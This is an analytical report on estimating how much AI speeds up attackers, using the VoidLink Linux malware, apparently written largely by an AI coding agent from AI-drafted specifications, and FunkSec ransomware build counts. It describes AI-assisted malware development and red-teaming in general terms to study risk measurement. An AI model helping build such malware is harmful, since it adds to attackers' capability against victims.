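# Estimating AI uplift from the speed of real incidents

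## What AI uplift is and three ways to measure it

AI uplift is the difference that artificial intelligence makes to what a person or group can do, compared with what they would have done without it. The term comes up most often in discussions of misuse, such as how much a chatbot helps someone plan a biological attack or break into a computer network. Researchers usually try to measure uplift with experiments, but security companies and AI developers now also publish accounts of real attacks in which the attackers used AI. Some of these accounts record how fast the attackers worked, which is called the incident tempo. They may give the number of days it took to write a piece of malware (software made to spy on, damage or take over someone else's computer), or how often a new version came out. Estimating uplift from tempo is difficult because it also requires knowing how fast the same attackers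 would have worked without AI, which nobody observed.

Organisations use the word "uplift" differently, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposal for common standards, lists several conflicting usages. RAND, an American research organisation, counts any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, applies the word to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model over an earlier one, with no human in the comparison. In Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026), it means how much more harm someone did with AI than without. The broadest usage is the most useful here, and it allows for uplift of zero or less. Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 experts who run uplift experiments for *RCTs for Frontier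 AI Governance* (2026), and they call the term a misnomer because some of these experiments find that AI does not improve people's performance.

### The missing half of the comparison

AI uplift is the comparison between the result a person gets on a task with AI, Y(1), and the result the same person would get on that task without it, Y(0). Statisticians call this setup the potential outcomes framework. Its central difficulty is that the person only does the task one way, so one of the two results is always missing. Having the person repeat the task without AI does not recover the missing result, because by then they have already solved the problem once.

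Measured uplift also depends on what "without AI" means. One of the experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed points out that programmers had autocomplete long before they had AI coding assistants, so any study of the assistants measures them against some baseline. Likewise, an attacker with no chatbot can still copy public code, buy a finished tool or search the web, and a fair comparison has to allow for these options.

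Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, express the comparison as a ratio:

U = performance with AI / performance without AI

A ratio of 1 means no uplift, and a ratio of 5 means that the person does five times as well. For speed, performance is the amount of work per day, which is 1 divided by the days the job takes. Put that into the formula and the fraction turns over:

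speed uplift = baseline time / observed time

The baseline is the estimate of how long the work would have taken without AI.

Suppose investigators establish that a gang wrote a piece of malware in 10 days using AI. If the gang would have needed 100 days without AI, the uplift is 10. If it would have needed 30 days, the uplift is 3, and if it would have needed 10, there is no uplift. The incident provides only the time taken with AI, so someone has to estimate the baseline, which is the time the gang would have needed without it. Any error in the baseline changes the uplift proportionally, so doubling the baseline doubles the uplift. Better forensic work does not help much, because it only makes the 10-day figure more precise.

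### Four things that people call uplift

Speed is also only one of the things AI might change. AI might help a person do the same work faster, succeed at it more often, or do more of it. It might also let someone do work they otherwise could not do at all. These effects are easy to confuse, and an invented example shows why they should be kept separate. In it, an experienced crew and a beginner each want to write malware and use it against companies.

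| Invented figures | Crew without AI | Crew with AI | Beginner without AI | Beginner with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days to write the malware | 20 | 5 | never finishes | 40 |
| Companies attacked per month | 10 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Share of attacks that succeed | 20% | 20% | none to count | 10% |

The crew writes its malware four times as fast, but it attacks as many companies as before and breaks into as many, perhaps because choosing victims and negotiating ransoms always took up most of the month. The beginner is slow and fails nine times in ten, but would not be attacking anyone without AI.

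An outside investigator sees only the two columns with AI, where the crew took 5 days and the beginner took 40. Going by tempo, AI seems to have mattered most for the crew, but anyone worried about the number of attackers in the world would say it mattered most for the beginner. If AI instead let the crew work on twenty companies at once without speeding up any single break-in, volume would rise twentyfold.

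The beginner's baseline performance is zero, so the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a flag for a novel capability that deserves the highest level of scrutiny. That is reasonable, but the ratio is a poor measure of the size of the uplift, because it would be infinite whether the beginner got into about one company every five months, as in the table, or fifty a month.

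*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, makes a coarser distinction between "capability uplift", which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, and "throughput uplift", which increases the scale and speed of attacks. Throughput uplift combines speed and volume, which diverged for the crew. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), which describes RAND's hacking experiment, reports completion and speed separately, which seems safer.

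Phishing, the sending of deceptive messages to get passwords or money out of people, is a real case that resembles the crew. Chatbots plainly make such messages quicker to write, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, looked for a surge in phishing after ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and did not find one. The FBI's complaint centre detected no notable increase in reported phishing from 2022 to 2023. A second series, from an industry group, rose gradually until March 2023 and then fell suddenly. The group attributed the fall to the closure of a service that gave away free web domains. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably never the bottleneck, but add that slow adoption could explain the same numbers. Their data also end well before today's models. Still, the case is a useful warning against assuming that faster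 work means more attacks.

### What experiments and tests can supply

In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI, then compare the two groups. The trial can't show any individual's uplift, but random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so researchers can use the observed results of the group without AI in place of the missing number, which is how the other group would have done without it. Random assignment also deals with confounders, meaning anything other than AI that changes the result. Inside a company, for instance, the most motivated people may take up AI first, and their output would then rise alongside their AI use even if the AI did nothing. In a trial, motivation doesn't affect who is assigned to use AI.

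Vaccaro and colleagues give the ratio where developers and researchers have published enough data, and it ranges from 0.94 (slightly worse with AI) to 2.5. All of these ratios compare scores, not times, and come from biological tasks. The only cybersecurity trial in their list had 62 volunteers and found no significant effect, and they give no ratio for it.

The main thing trials lack is realism. Researchers have to narrow the task to make it testable, so a null result on one route to an attack does not rule out uplift on other routes. An expert working on a cybersecurity trial, worried about the laboratory set-up, told Paskov and colleagues, "if it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift that's given?" People in the field also disagree about what a trial should deliver. *Principles and Guidelines* calls for a very strict statistical threshold before anyone announces a new effect.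 Vaccaro and colleagues want large samples and lenient corrections, because they consider missing a dangerous effect worse than a false alarm. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) rejects formal hypothesis testing for such studies and recommends a rich description of how people's behaviour changes. That last approach may well teach more about how AI helps, but it would not produce a number to compare with an incident.

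Capability evaluations test an AI system either without a human participant or with one who only operates the system. Evaluators give the system a set task and see whether it succeeds. In cybersecurity, the usual task is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the system must break into a specially prepared computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. This often requires an exploit, which is code or a technique that takes advantage of a software flaw. In red teaming, testers play the attacker and try to get harmful help from a model. Evaluators control the task and conditions, and they can repeat the same test on newer models, which would be expensive to do with a trial.

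A high score, however, shows what the AI can do, not how much it adds to what the attacker could have done anyway. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that red-team exercises stop as soon as the harmful content appears, and that the reports rarely include a baseline for a motivated person with ordinary tools. Evaluators can add a baseline by timing the AI against a human or against non-AI tools, as Rodriguez and colleagues propose, which measures the speed ratio under laboratory conditions. Even with a baseline, gaps remain. Lukošiūtė and Swanda divide risk assessment into identifying the hazard, estimating how often it will occur and estimating how bad it will be. On their account, a capability test covers only the first and part of the second, because it leaves out whether attackers will take up the tool and what damage would follow. Most tests also have no one defending the target.

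### Why anyone would turn to real incidents

Field indicators are measures that come from real events. Unlike the experiments, they involve real attackers, motives, victims and defences. Much of the evidence comes from telemetry, the records that security products and AI services automatically collect about activity on them. But the investigator controls none of the conditions, including whether the attacker uses AI, and cannot compare the attack with the same one carried out without it.

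The main argument for accepting this is that trials have weaknesses too. Threat actors, the people or groups behind attacks, do not sign up for experiments, so researchers recruit students or security professionals, who differ from criminals in skill, motives and constraints. Trials are also slow. Paskov and colleagues estimate that a rigorous study of long tasks takes months or years from design to completion, and repeating it for a new model means recruiting new participants.

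Models also improve while a trial is being run and published. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, the UK AI Security Institute found that the length of the cyber tasks newer models could complete had doubled in 4.7 months. RAND's trial began in September 2025 and was published at the end of May 2026, long enough for nearly two doublings at that pace. Its participants had used models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 as chatbots. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that by April 2026, newer AI agents (systems that use tools to carry out a series of actions) could solve each of the same challenges in under an hour. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting each new model's uplift from its benchmark scores and using trials only for spot checks. That would help with the delay, but the people in the underlying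 trials would still not be attackers.

Real incidents are therefore worth examining, though they have not revealed much about AI uplift so far. Rodriguez and colleagues analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. Such a collection shows which parts of an attack people bring to a chatbot, but not how much they gained from it. According to a summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by the law firm Hogan Lovells, it is difficult to confirm whether AI has increased the number of real-world incidents at all.

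Three field indicators relate specifically to speed. The simplest is development speed, the time from the start of work to a tool that runs. This is the observed time in the ratio. The baseline has to come from another source, typically an expert's judgment of how long such a tool should take to build.

Iteration cadence is the number of new versions of a tool that appear in a given time. Investigators can measure it by counting builds, which are runnable versions of a program produced from its source code. More versions count as faster work, so the ratio here is the observed cadence divided by the baseline cadence. If a group was active before it started using AI, its earlier cadence can serve as the baseline. This is better than an expert's guess, though much else about the group may have changed since. Builds also differ in how much they change, from a major new feature to a corrected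 typo.

The remaining indicator is a mismatch with a stated timeline, meaning the schedule in the project's own documents. If the schedule is twelve weeks and the tool is running after four, the ratio is 3. Both numbers seem to come from the incident itself, which is unusual, but the twelve weeks is only a forecast. People pad their schedules, and they beat or miss them for reasons unrelated to AI. The ratio measures uplift only if twelve weeks was a fair estimate of how long these particular people would have needed without AI. If whoever drew up the schedule was already counting on AI to do the work, it wasn't an estimate of that.

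## VoidLink: a 30-week plan and a working program in a week

VoidLink is malware for Linux, the operating system that most cloud servers run. It is probably the clearest published case of a project beating its stated timeline. The planning files set out 20 to 30 weeks of work for three teams, but a test report from one week after the plan shows the program already working. Dividing 30 weeks by one week gives an uplift of 30. Both numbers are uncertain, and other ways of calculating the uplift give results from about 2 to more than 1,000.

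### The samples and the leaked files

In December 2025, analysts at the Israeli security company Check Point found a small group of Linux malware samples they had never seen before. The samples still contained debugging information, which programmers normally remove before release, so the analysts thought they were builds of an unfinished product. Check Point Research's *Unveiling VoidLink* (2026), published on 13 January, describes an ambitious product with an implant (the part that runs on a victim's machine), a web page for controlling many implants at once, and 37 plug-ins. The analysts wrote of "developers", in the plural, with strong skills in several programming languages, and they thought the design pointed to a commercial product. They had seen no real infections.

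Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026), which followed a week later, gives a very different account of where the malware came from. Investigators saw its source code, design documents and schedules only because the developer had mistakenly left a server folder open to anyone. They rarely get access to such material.

The earliest planning document is dated 27 November 2025. It sets out 20 weeks of "sprints", short blocks of work with their own task lists, and divides them among three teams, each with its own programming language. Elsewhere in the same article, Check Point describes a 30-week effort, and at one point more than 30 weeks, without explaining the difference. S2W's *VoidLink* (2026), a summary by another security company, gives the projection as 20 to 30 weeks.

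A test report from 4 December showed that VoidLink worked and had more than 88,000 lines of code. By then someone had also uploaded a runnable copy to VirusTotal, a public service that checks suspicious files, and that upload prompted Check Point's investigation. The upload gives some evidence from outside the developer's own files for the end of the week, but the start date of 27 November comes only from the date on the oldest planning document.

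### From three teams to one developer

The schedules at first looked like the paperwork of a well-funded organisation. But Check Point had been tracking new versions of VoidLink, and the malware was gaining features much faster than the plan implied, so the analysts went back to the files.

The planning documents were unusually detailed and had the uniform layout typical of a language model's output. The leak also included helper files that TRAE, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, creates automatically. These files contained parts of the developer's opening instructions. The source code followed the written coding rules so closely that Check Point had little doubt the agent had worked from them. In Check Point's reconstruction, the developer gave the AI some rough aims and existing material, the AI turned them into a design and a schedule for three fictional teams, and the agent then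 wrote the code one sprint at a time. Check Point concluded that a single person had probably run the whole project and had a working implant in under a week.

The leaked files are strong evidence that AI wrote most of the code, but the case for a single developer is weaker. Check Point calls a single developer "likely" and offers no separate evidence about the number of people. It is just the natural guess once we know that a model invented the three teams.

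Other analysts found signs of AI in the program itself. Sysdig, a cloud security company, published its *VoidLink threat analysis* (2026) on 16 January, four days before Check Point disclosed the leak, so the leak can't have influenced it. Sysdig put the probability of AI assistance at 70 to 80 per cent, citing perfectly uniform debugging messages, the placeholder name "John Doe", and the same version number on one component after another. Downing, in *VoidLink*, a later analysis for the security company Ontinue, examined a start-up routine with numbered phases. The numbers go up to 8 but skip 7, and two functions are both phase 5. Downing attributes this to the model writing the pieces in response to separate prompts, with nobody making sure that they fitted together.

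These analysts disagree about how skilled the developer was. Sysdig thinks an expert designed the system and left the routine parts to AI, while Downing sees little human oversight. Elastic Security Labs' *Illuminating VoidLink*, which examines leaked source code for the component that hides the malware, falls between these views. Some comments in the code explain things that no experienced programmer of the kernel (the core of the operating system) would bother to explain. But the files include ten successive versions of one component, along with copies built for particular systems, so a person must have been testing the results and trying again.

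Sysdig credited a human expert partly because the code comments were in precise technical Chinese. Check Point later showed that the AI had been writing planning documents in Chinese, which makes the comments much weaker evidence of a human expert.

The baseline depends on the developer's skill. Sysdig's expert would presumably have finished eventually without AI, so the ratio is finite. Elastic thinks that someone who understands the concepts but can't write kernel code could now produce such a component by going back and forth with a model. For that person the true baseline may be "never", which no schedule would show.

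### Check Point's re-enactment

Check Point also tried to repeat the work by loading the leaked specifications into the ordinary version of TRAE and having a model implement them sprint by sprint. The resulting code resembled VoidLink's in structure and content. Check Point attributes the resemblance to the specifications, which left little room for interpretation and defined what each feature had to do to pass its tests. A human still had to do the testing, fit the parts together and refine the documents.

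The re-enactment is good evidence that AI can write this kind of code from those documents, so there is no need to suppose a hidden team of programmers. It is much weaker evidence about speed. Check Point calls the coding quick but doesn't say how long the whole job took. The analysts also worked from existing documents, so the re-enactment leaves out the design stage and whatever time the developer had spent on the aims and architecture.

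More importantly, nobody wrote the same program without AI. A second group of programmers doing so from the same specifications would have provided a baseline, though it might have cost many months' salaries.

### When the work began

The developer started with some existing material. TRAE's helper files refer to an earlier document on the architecture of the control system and to an existing code repository. Check Point infers that the developer gave the model a minimal codebase, which was then completely rewritten during the project. The earlier material could have taken anywhere from an afternoon to a year to produce, and the week does not include that time.

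Cisco's threat research group, Talos, then raised the possibility that the project started much earlier. *New threat actor, UAT-9921, leverages VoidLink framework in campaigns* (10 February 2026) describes victims from September 2025 to January 2026, mostly in technology and some in finance. The September victims predate the project's supposed start by at least two months.

Talos does not think this necessarily contradicts Check Point. It says the leaked documents concern version 2.0, while the malware it observed was still version 1.0. If that is right, the developer spent the week after 27 November on a new version of malware that already worked well enough to use.

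Check Point has not confirmed any of this. Pedro Drimel Neto, who leads malware analysis at the company, wrote in a reply published by The Hacker News (2026) that Check Point had seen no evidence of anyone using VoidLink in September and could not verify activity outside its own data.

VoidLink records what its operators do and gives different users different levels of access, which is unusual in malware but useful to anyone who works under legal or corporate supervision. Talos therefore cannot rule out that the activity was part of a security exercise, in which a red team attacks an organisation to test its defences. If so, we would have to reconsider what the attacks show about harm, but the November start date would still be wrong because the program was already in use in September.

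The code that Elastic examined is consistent with an earlier start but does not prove one. Elastic counts at least four generations of the hiding component, each adapted to newer versions of Linux or to newer defences. Their order is known but their dates are not, so the developer could have written them before 27 November, during the reported week of development or in the weeks after it. A developer with an AI agent might be able to write four generations in seven days, but a longer history seems more likely because someone was also testing the results on real systems.

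Talos also found that the group did not appear to use AI tools in the break-ins themselves. So even if AI sped up the malware's development, there is no sign that it sped up the attacks.

### The ratio under different assumptions

Talos gives a different development time, "around two months", and considers it hard for a small team to achieve without an AI-enabled editor. It attributes the figure to earlier reporting and does not explain it. The figure may come from the time between the plan of 27 November and Check Point's second article on 20 January, which is just under eight weeks.

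If the work started in September, it had been going for about 13 weeks by 4 December. Dividing each of the two planned durations by each possible working time gives the following ratios.

| Time the work took | Against 20 weeks | Against 30 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week (27 November to 4 December) | 20 | 30 |
| About 2 months (Talos's figure) | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| About 13 weeks (early September to 4 December) | 1.5 | 2.3 |

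The headline ratio of 30 uses the most favourable value for both the planned time and the actual time. Moving the start date to September divides the ratio by 13, even though the evidence about AI hasn't changed.

The project may have taken even longer than 13 weeks, because the first victims Talos knows of date from September and someone must have written the malware before then. If work began in early May 2025, it took 30 weeks to reach the December test report, which matches the 30-week plan and makes the ratio exactly 1. For the 20-week plan, a start in mid-July would give the same ratio.

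But if Talos is right about the versions, the September calculation understates AI uplift in one respect, because it compares the time taken for versions 1.0 and 2.0 together with a plan for version 2.0 alone. A fair baseline would include the time that version 1.0 would have taken without AI, which nobody has estimated.

The problem with the one-week calculation is that the plan covers the whole project, whereas 4 December is the date of the first working version. Check Point later saw the developer add more components, and in January it still described most parts as close to completion. One networking feature was unfinished, one plug-in was a test that did nothing, and another would not have worked because the developer had compiled it for the wrong operating system.

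If the plan had scheduled its first working version for week 6, the like-for-like ratio would be 6, even with every date in the leak correct. Two months better matches the amount of work in the plan, so a ratio of 2 to 4 is easier to defend than 30, though it still relies on the plan's estimate of how long the job should take.

The plan could overstate the uplift, but it could also understate it, because all of these ratios compare calendar time for three teams with calendar time for what was probably one person. If each team had only one member and the work divides neatly, one developer working alone would need 90 weeks. The ratio would then be 90 if the program took one week, or about 10 if it took two months. With larger teams, it would be higher still.

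### A baseline from the number of lines

It is possible to ignore the plan altogether and estimate the baseline from the size of the program. A standard formula for this is COCOMO, the Constructive Cost Model, which the software engineer Barry Boehm published in 1981. In its basic form, for relatively simple projects, it reads:

effort in person-months = 2.4 × (thousands of lines of code)^1.05

The exponent is slightly above 1, so effort grows a little faster than size. VoidLink had 88 thousand lines. Raising 88 to the power 1.05 gives about 110, and multiplying by 2.4 gives about 264 person-months, or 22 years of work for one person. A week is about 0.23 of a month, and dividing 264 by 0.23 gives a ratio of roughly 1,150.

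COCOMO has a companion formula for calendar time, which *MASCOT* (2025), a study of malware source code, also uses:

development time in months = 2.5 × effort^0.38

For 264 person-months, this gives about 21 months. Dividing the effort by the time gives a team of about 13 people. The calendar ratio of 21 months to one week is about 90.

A thousandfold uplift is absurd. COCOMO expects a lone programmer to produce only about 107 finished lines a week, including time for design and testing, so any project in which a model writes the code will look extremely fast by that standard. To the extent that the formula works, it does so because human programmers have to think about most of the lines they write, which makes line count a rough measure of that thinking. But a language model can add a thousand lines at almost no cost.

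Models also tend to write more lines than the job needs. Sysdig found response templates that covered every conceivable field, and Elastic found a comment explaining a three-line loop. A person working without AI would write a shorter program or adapt an existing one, so the baseline should be the time needed for a program that does the same job.

Check Point also does not specify whether the 88,000 lines, a count from the project's own test report, include comments or code from the original repository. Excluding such lines would not fix the calculation. Even if they made up nine-tenths of the total, the remaining 8,800 lines would still imply about 24 person-months of work and a ratio of about 100.

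Researchers applied COCOMO to malware well before VoidLink. *The MalSource Dataset* (2018) covers 456 samples dating back to 1975 and finds that size and estimated effort grew nearly tenfold per decade. *Exploring the connection between coding habits and cognitive styles in malware developers* (2026) uses the same constants as the calculation above. It estimates 0.40 person-months for its median malware sample and 2.53 for its largest, so the VoidLink estimate is about a hundred times the larger figure. These figures, too, are estimates from code size, not recorded hours.

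Another caveat in the 2026 study is that some of its highest values come from heavily obfuscated code, which is deliberately made hard to read. Obfuscation adds lines without adding much work. *MASCOT* notes that malware authors sometimes alter their comments to avoid detection. So line counts were already an unreliable measure of the effort behind malware when people wrote all of it.

### Why the plan is a weak baseline

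In its second article, Check Point mostly attributed the 30-week figure to the documents. In a later digest of AI threats, Check Point Research (2026) describes VoidLink as what "normally would have been a 30-week engineering effort across three teams". Here Check Point uses the plan as a baseline, without giving new evidence about how long such work takes.

No team ever worked to the plan, so nobody corrected its schedule against actual progress. A software company that schedules 30 weeks usually has some experience of what its staff can do, and it finds out that a forecast is bad when it misses deadlines. The model was also writing a plan to organise the work, not predicting how long a particular developer would need. It may have divided the project among three teams over many weeks mostly because that is the usual format of such documents.

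CTech, an Israeli technology news site, explains the gap by saying that the model planned for a human team and then did the work itself. If so, the 30 weeks is at least an estimate of the right quantity, human working time. Or the model may have been predicting how long the project would really take with AI doing the coding, in which case it was badly wrong. Researchers have tested language models on both kinds of estimate.

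Models have overestimated their own working time in tests. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked four models how long they would need for each of 68 tasks, such as writing or debugging code, and then timed them. The median estimate from GPT-5, which came out a few months before VoidLink, was about six times too long. It predicted human-scale durations for work that took seconds. Two smaller open models underestimated their times, and their estimates had no significant relationship to the actual times. In six longer tasks with tools, which are closer to what TRAE's agent does, the estimates were off by a factor of 5 to 10.

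Newer models estimate time more accurately. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) had three agents forecast their own running times on 222 tasks and compared the forecasts with actual runs. GPT-5.6 Sol overestimated by a factor of about 3 on average, GPT-6 Astra by 1.4 and Fable 5.1 by 1.3. In a preliminary study, Sol's estimates for a skilled human were about three times as long as those for itself, and an earlier Fable model's were about four times as long. These models evidently give different estimates for a skilled human and for themselves, at least when someone explicitly asks about each, but there is no sign that VoidLink's developer did so.

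If the 30 weeks was a forecast of the AI's own time, the project beat its schedule partly because the schedule was wrong. An agent that overestimates its own running time sixfold will, on average, finish in a sixth of the planned time, even on jobs where it is no faster than a person, so a gap of that size can occur without any uplift.

The results are more encouraging for estimates of human working time. Anthropic had Claude estimate how long software tasks would take a person and found "promising accuracy" when it compared the answers with developers' own estimates and with recorded working times. According to a summary by AI Native Landscape, the rank correlation with the recorded times was 0.44 for Claude and 0.50 for the developers, where 1 means the tasks are in exactly the right order. Claude also tended to overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones. If it does the same for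 projects of several months, a 30-week plan for human teams would be too short, and the ratios based on it too low.

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a similar check while analysing records of its own staff's work with coding agents. A model estimated how long each task would take without AI, and METR compared its estimates with 34 made by staff. On average, the model's estimates were within a factor of 2 to 3 of the staff's. Nobody did the tasks again without AI, so neither set of estimates was checked against actual times.

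If the same margin of error, a factor of 3 in either direction, applied to VoidLink, the 30-week plan could represent anything from 10 to 90 weeks of work. With two months of actual work, the speed ratio would then be between about 1.1 and 10, before allowing for any doubt about the start date. Even this range is probably too narrow, because METR and Anthropic tested models on individual software tasks, not on projects that would occupy three teams for half a year.

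The malware analysts' reactions may be a better guide than the plan to how long VoidLink would have taken without AI. Before Check Point knew about the AI, it took the malware for a larger development effort by an advanced group. Talos, which did know, thought a small team would have struggled to match the pace by hand. Both judgments suggest that AI saved the developer a good deal of time, but neither company estimated how many weeks the work would have taken without it.

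## FunkSec and 405 AI-linked malware samples: how often new versions appear

VoidLink came with a written plan, which gave investigators a schedule to compare the work with. Most malware comes with no documents, so the main visible sign of speed is how often a new version appears. In August 2026 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, inferred AI assistance from this iteration cadence. It had found seven builds of FunkSec, ransomware that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them, all made within six days. But ransomware groups were putting out new files at that pace, and sometimes far faster, before chatbots existed, so the builds provide very little evidence about uplift. The same study had a more useful finding, that only 12 of 405 AI-linked files had reached the company's customers.

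### How Unit 42 gathered the samples

Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) draws its 405 files from Palo Alto's own file-analysis service, VirusTotal and published research. The team identified each file by its hash, a fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. Changing a single byte changes the hash, so the altered file counts as a new "sample".

The inclusion rule was deliberately broad, covering files in which AI was a working part of the malware, played a role in its delivery or only appeared in its branding. The collection therefore includes both programs that query a language model as they run and cryptocurrency miners with "ChatGPT" in the filename.

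Unit 42 then searched its customers' telemetry for the 405 hashes. Records from protected computers, covering December 2024 to June 2025, contained 12 of them, or 3%. Network records, which went back to June 2024, contained 15 to 20. The data ended 14 months before the study came out. Unit 42 does not say when it collected the files, but any that first appeared after June 2025 could not have matched. VoidLink, for example, became known only in December 2025.

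Unit 42 sorts the files that never reached a customer into demonstration code, uploads by companies testing their own defences, and ordinary malware with AI branding. Demonstration code is the largest group, though Unit 42 gives no numbers. Some of it demanded ransom payments to a Bitcoin address from which nobody could collect the money.

### Seven builds or eight

Unit 42 counts seven FunkSec variants in its text, compiled from 1 to 6 January 2025, but lists eight FunkSec files in its table. Eight of the 12 files in the telemetry must be FunkSec, because the other four malware families contributed one each. The extra file may be slightly older, since Malware Analysis Space's *FunkSec Ransomware and Rust Reverse Analysis* (2025) describes a FunkSec build, apparently one of the eight, with a compilation date of 31 December 2024.

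The choice of dates changes the estimated pace much more than adding or removing one file does. Seven builds in six days is about eight a week. The rate falls to about two a week, or eight builds in 26 days, if we count from 15 December, when an early piece of FunkSec's source code appeared on VirusTotal, to 10 January, when Check Point Research published *FunkSec* (2025), which listed all eight files. Measuring from the first build in a burst to the last gives a high rate because it leaves out the quiet weeks on either side.

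### What a build count measures

The files contain several project names, including "Dev", "Funksec" and "Darkzone". Unit 42 takes these as signs that a developer was reworking one program under different names. That seems right, but renaming a project and compiling it again takes minutes, with or without AI.

Some builds brought changes. Check Point Research reports that FunkSec's website advertised new features with each version, often only days apart, and that the malware had reached version 1.5 by 10 January. Other changes were smaller, such as the group name in two nearly identical ransom notes, one of which names FunkSec and the other Ghost Algeria.

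The developer may also have been rebuilding the program to get it past antivirus software. Most versions were uploaded to VirusTotal from Algeria, and Check Point's analysts think the developer probably uploaded them. The group boasted that only three antivirus engines detected version 1.5. *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal* (van Liebergen, Caballero and colleagues, 2022) says that malware developers often use VirusTotal to test a file, revising it until no engine flags it. A developer doing this would produce many builds without necessarily adding any new functions.

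A high count of versions can mean that the developer struggled to get the program working, since each failed attempt leaves another build behind. *Decrypted* (Zezula, 2025), published with a free tool for recovering files that FunkSec had locked, found that the samples "mostly fail to work". ANY.RUN, a malware-analysis service, also found some that barely functioned.

*Malware Lineage in the Wild* (Ul Haq, Chica and colleagues, 2017) counts real versions instead of files by treating files with the same set of functions (self-contained pieces of code) as one version. Across 7,793 files from ten malware families, this reduced the count by a factor of 26 on average. In one family, 1,354 files came down to six versions.

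The reduction would be much smaller for FunkSec. Ul Haq and colleagues studied packed malware, where the author disguises one finished program in many ways. The FunkSec file that Malware Analysis Space examined was not packed, and Unit 42's builds have different compilation dates, so someone compiled the program repeatedly. But Unit 42 does not publish a comparison of the builds' functions, so we do not know how many of the eight files differ in what they can do.

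### Ransomware releases before chatbots

A baseline for how often FunkSec releases new versions would have to come from ransomware that people wrote without language models. Plenty of it exists, but the measured pace depends almost entirely on what one counts as a new version.

Cerber, which appeared in 2016, is the extreme case. Reports at the time described its server as producing a file with a new hash every 15 seconds. MalwareTech's *How Cerber’s Hash Factory Works* (2016) compared two of these files and found identical code, with differences only in some unused random data. Cerber's numbered versions came out much more slowly, though sometimes only a day apart, according to Trend Micro's *Cerber Version 6 Shows How Far the Ransomware Has Come*.

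GandCrab, from 2018, is a closer match for FunkSec. Its developers also released a poorly made program and improved it as they went. Within a week of police and security companies releasing a free decryption tool, the developers released a new version that fixed a serious flaw in the encryption. *The GandCrab Ransomware Mindset* (Herzog, 2018) also reports that GandCrab's most active distributor had spread over 700 different samples in a month. A Trend Micro executive told Dark Reading (2018) that the developers' frequent iteration was unusual in malware, though not unheard of.

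| What the count includes | Observed pace | Files or versions per week |
|---|---|---|
| Cerber files with identical code | one every 15 seconds | about 40,000 |
| GandCrab samples from one distributor | over 700 in a month | about 160 |
| Cerber's numbered versions, at their fastest | a day apart | 7 |
| GandCrab's improved version | within a week | about 1 |
| FunkSec builds, January 2025 | seven in six days | about 8 |

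Dividing FunkSec's eight builds a week by GandCrab's one improved version gives an uplift of 8. The uplift is just over 1 if the baseline is Cerber's fastest numbered releases, and 0.05 if it is the GandCrab distributor's samples, which would mean that AI made FunkSec 20 times slower. None of these is a sensible estimate. The first is the closest to a fair comparison, but only if every FunkSec build was as big an improvement as GandCrab's new version, and the evidence above suggests otherwise.

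By 2022, making a new build did not require programming. That September, two months before ChatGPT came out, someone leaked the builder for LockBit, a leading ransomware program. The builder turns a settings file into a customised copy of the ransomware. Securelist's *Lockbit leak, research opportunities on tools leaked from TAs* covers 396 LockBit samples. Most were made with the leaked tools, and many used the default settings with few changes. Attackers who use AI can also automate rebuilding, as a group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 did. A high build count may therefore reflect the automation more than the AI model.

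### Arguing in a circle

Unit 42 calls seven builds in six days "a pace that suggests LLM-assisted development" (LLM stands for large language model). In its conclusion, it cites the same pace as a sign that AI speeds up ransomware development, although it had inferred the use of AI from that pace. Unit 42 hedged that claim, but Kovacs (2026) covered the study for the news site SecurityWeek under a headline without the hedge, *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate*.

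Labelling groups as AI-assisted because they work fast can inflate an estimate of AI uplift. Suppose there are 100 ransomware groups, none of which uses AI. Ten groups release one build a week, ten release two, and so on up to ten builds a week. An analyst who treats speed as a sign of AI labels every group with seven or more builds a week as AI-assisted. The 40 labelled groups average 8.5 builds a week and the other 60 average 3.5, so the analyst calculates an uplift of 2.4 that comes entirely from the labelling rule.

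Evidence other than the build dates makes us fairly confident that FunkSec's developer used AI, so we don't have to infer AI use from speed. Check Point Research found code comments in perfect English, though the group's members otherwise wrote English badly. The group had also released its own AI chatbot for criminal work and linked the ransomware's development to AI in its posts. However, according to Zezula, its members put AI's share of their operations at only about 20%.

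That removes the circularity but does not supply a baseline, because there is no earlier AI-free period that shows how fast this developer worked. The same style of comment appears in the source code linked to the ransomware, and part of that code was on VirusTotal two weeks before the first known build.

Unit 42's inference is more plausible because FunkSec's developer seems to have been a novice. Check Point's analysts thought so, and another member of the group once asked on a forum what hackers do with leaked data. GandCrab's developers could fix an encryption flaw in days because they were capable programmers. A beginner working that fast would be more surprising, and AI is a natural explanation. But AI may then have mainly helped the developer to write working ransomware at all, which the number of builds in a week does not measure.

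### What the 3% shows

The 3% figure concerns deployment, which is a separate problem from making malware. FunkSec, for example, listed more than 85 victims in December 2024, more than any other ransomware group that month, yet its first known ransomware build dates from the last day of December. Zezula infers that the gang began by stealing data and threatening to publish it, and added encryption later. The total had reached 113 by 15 March 2025, the date of the last known victim, so fewer than 30 victims came after the burst of development.

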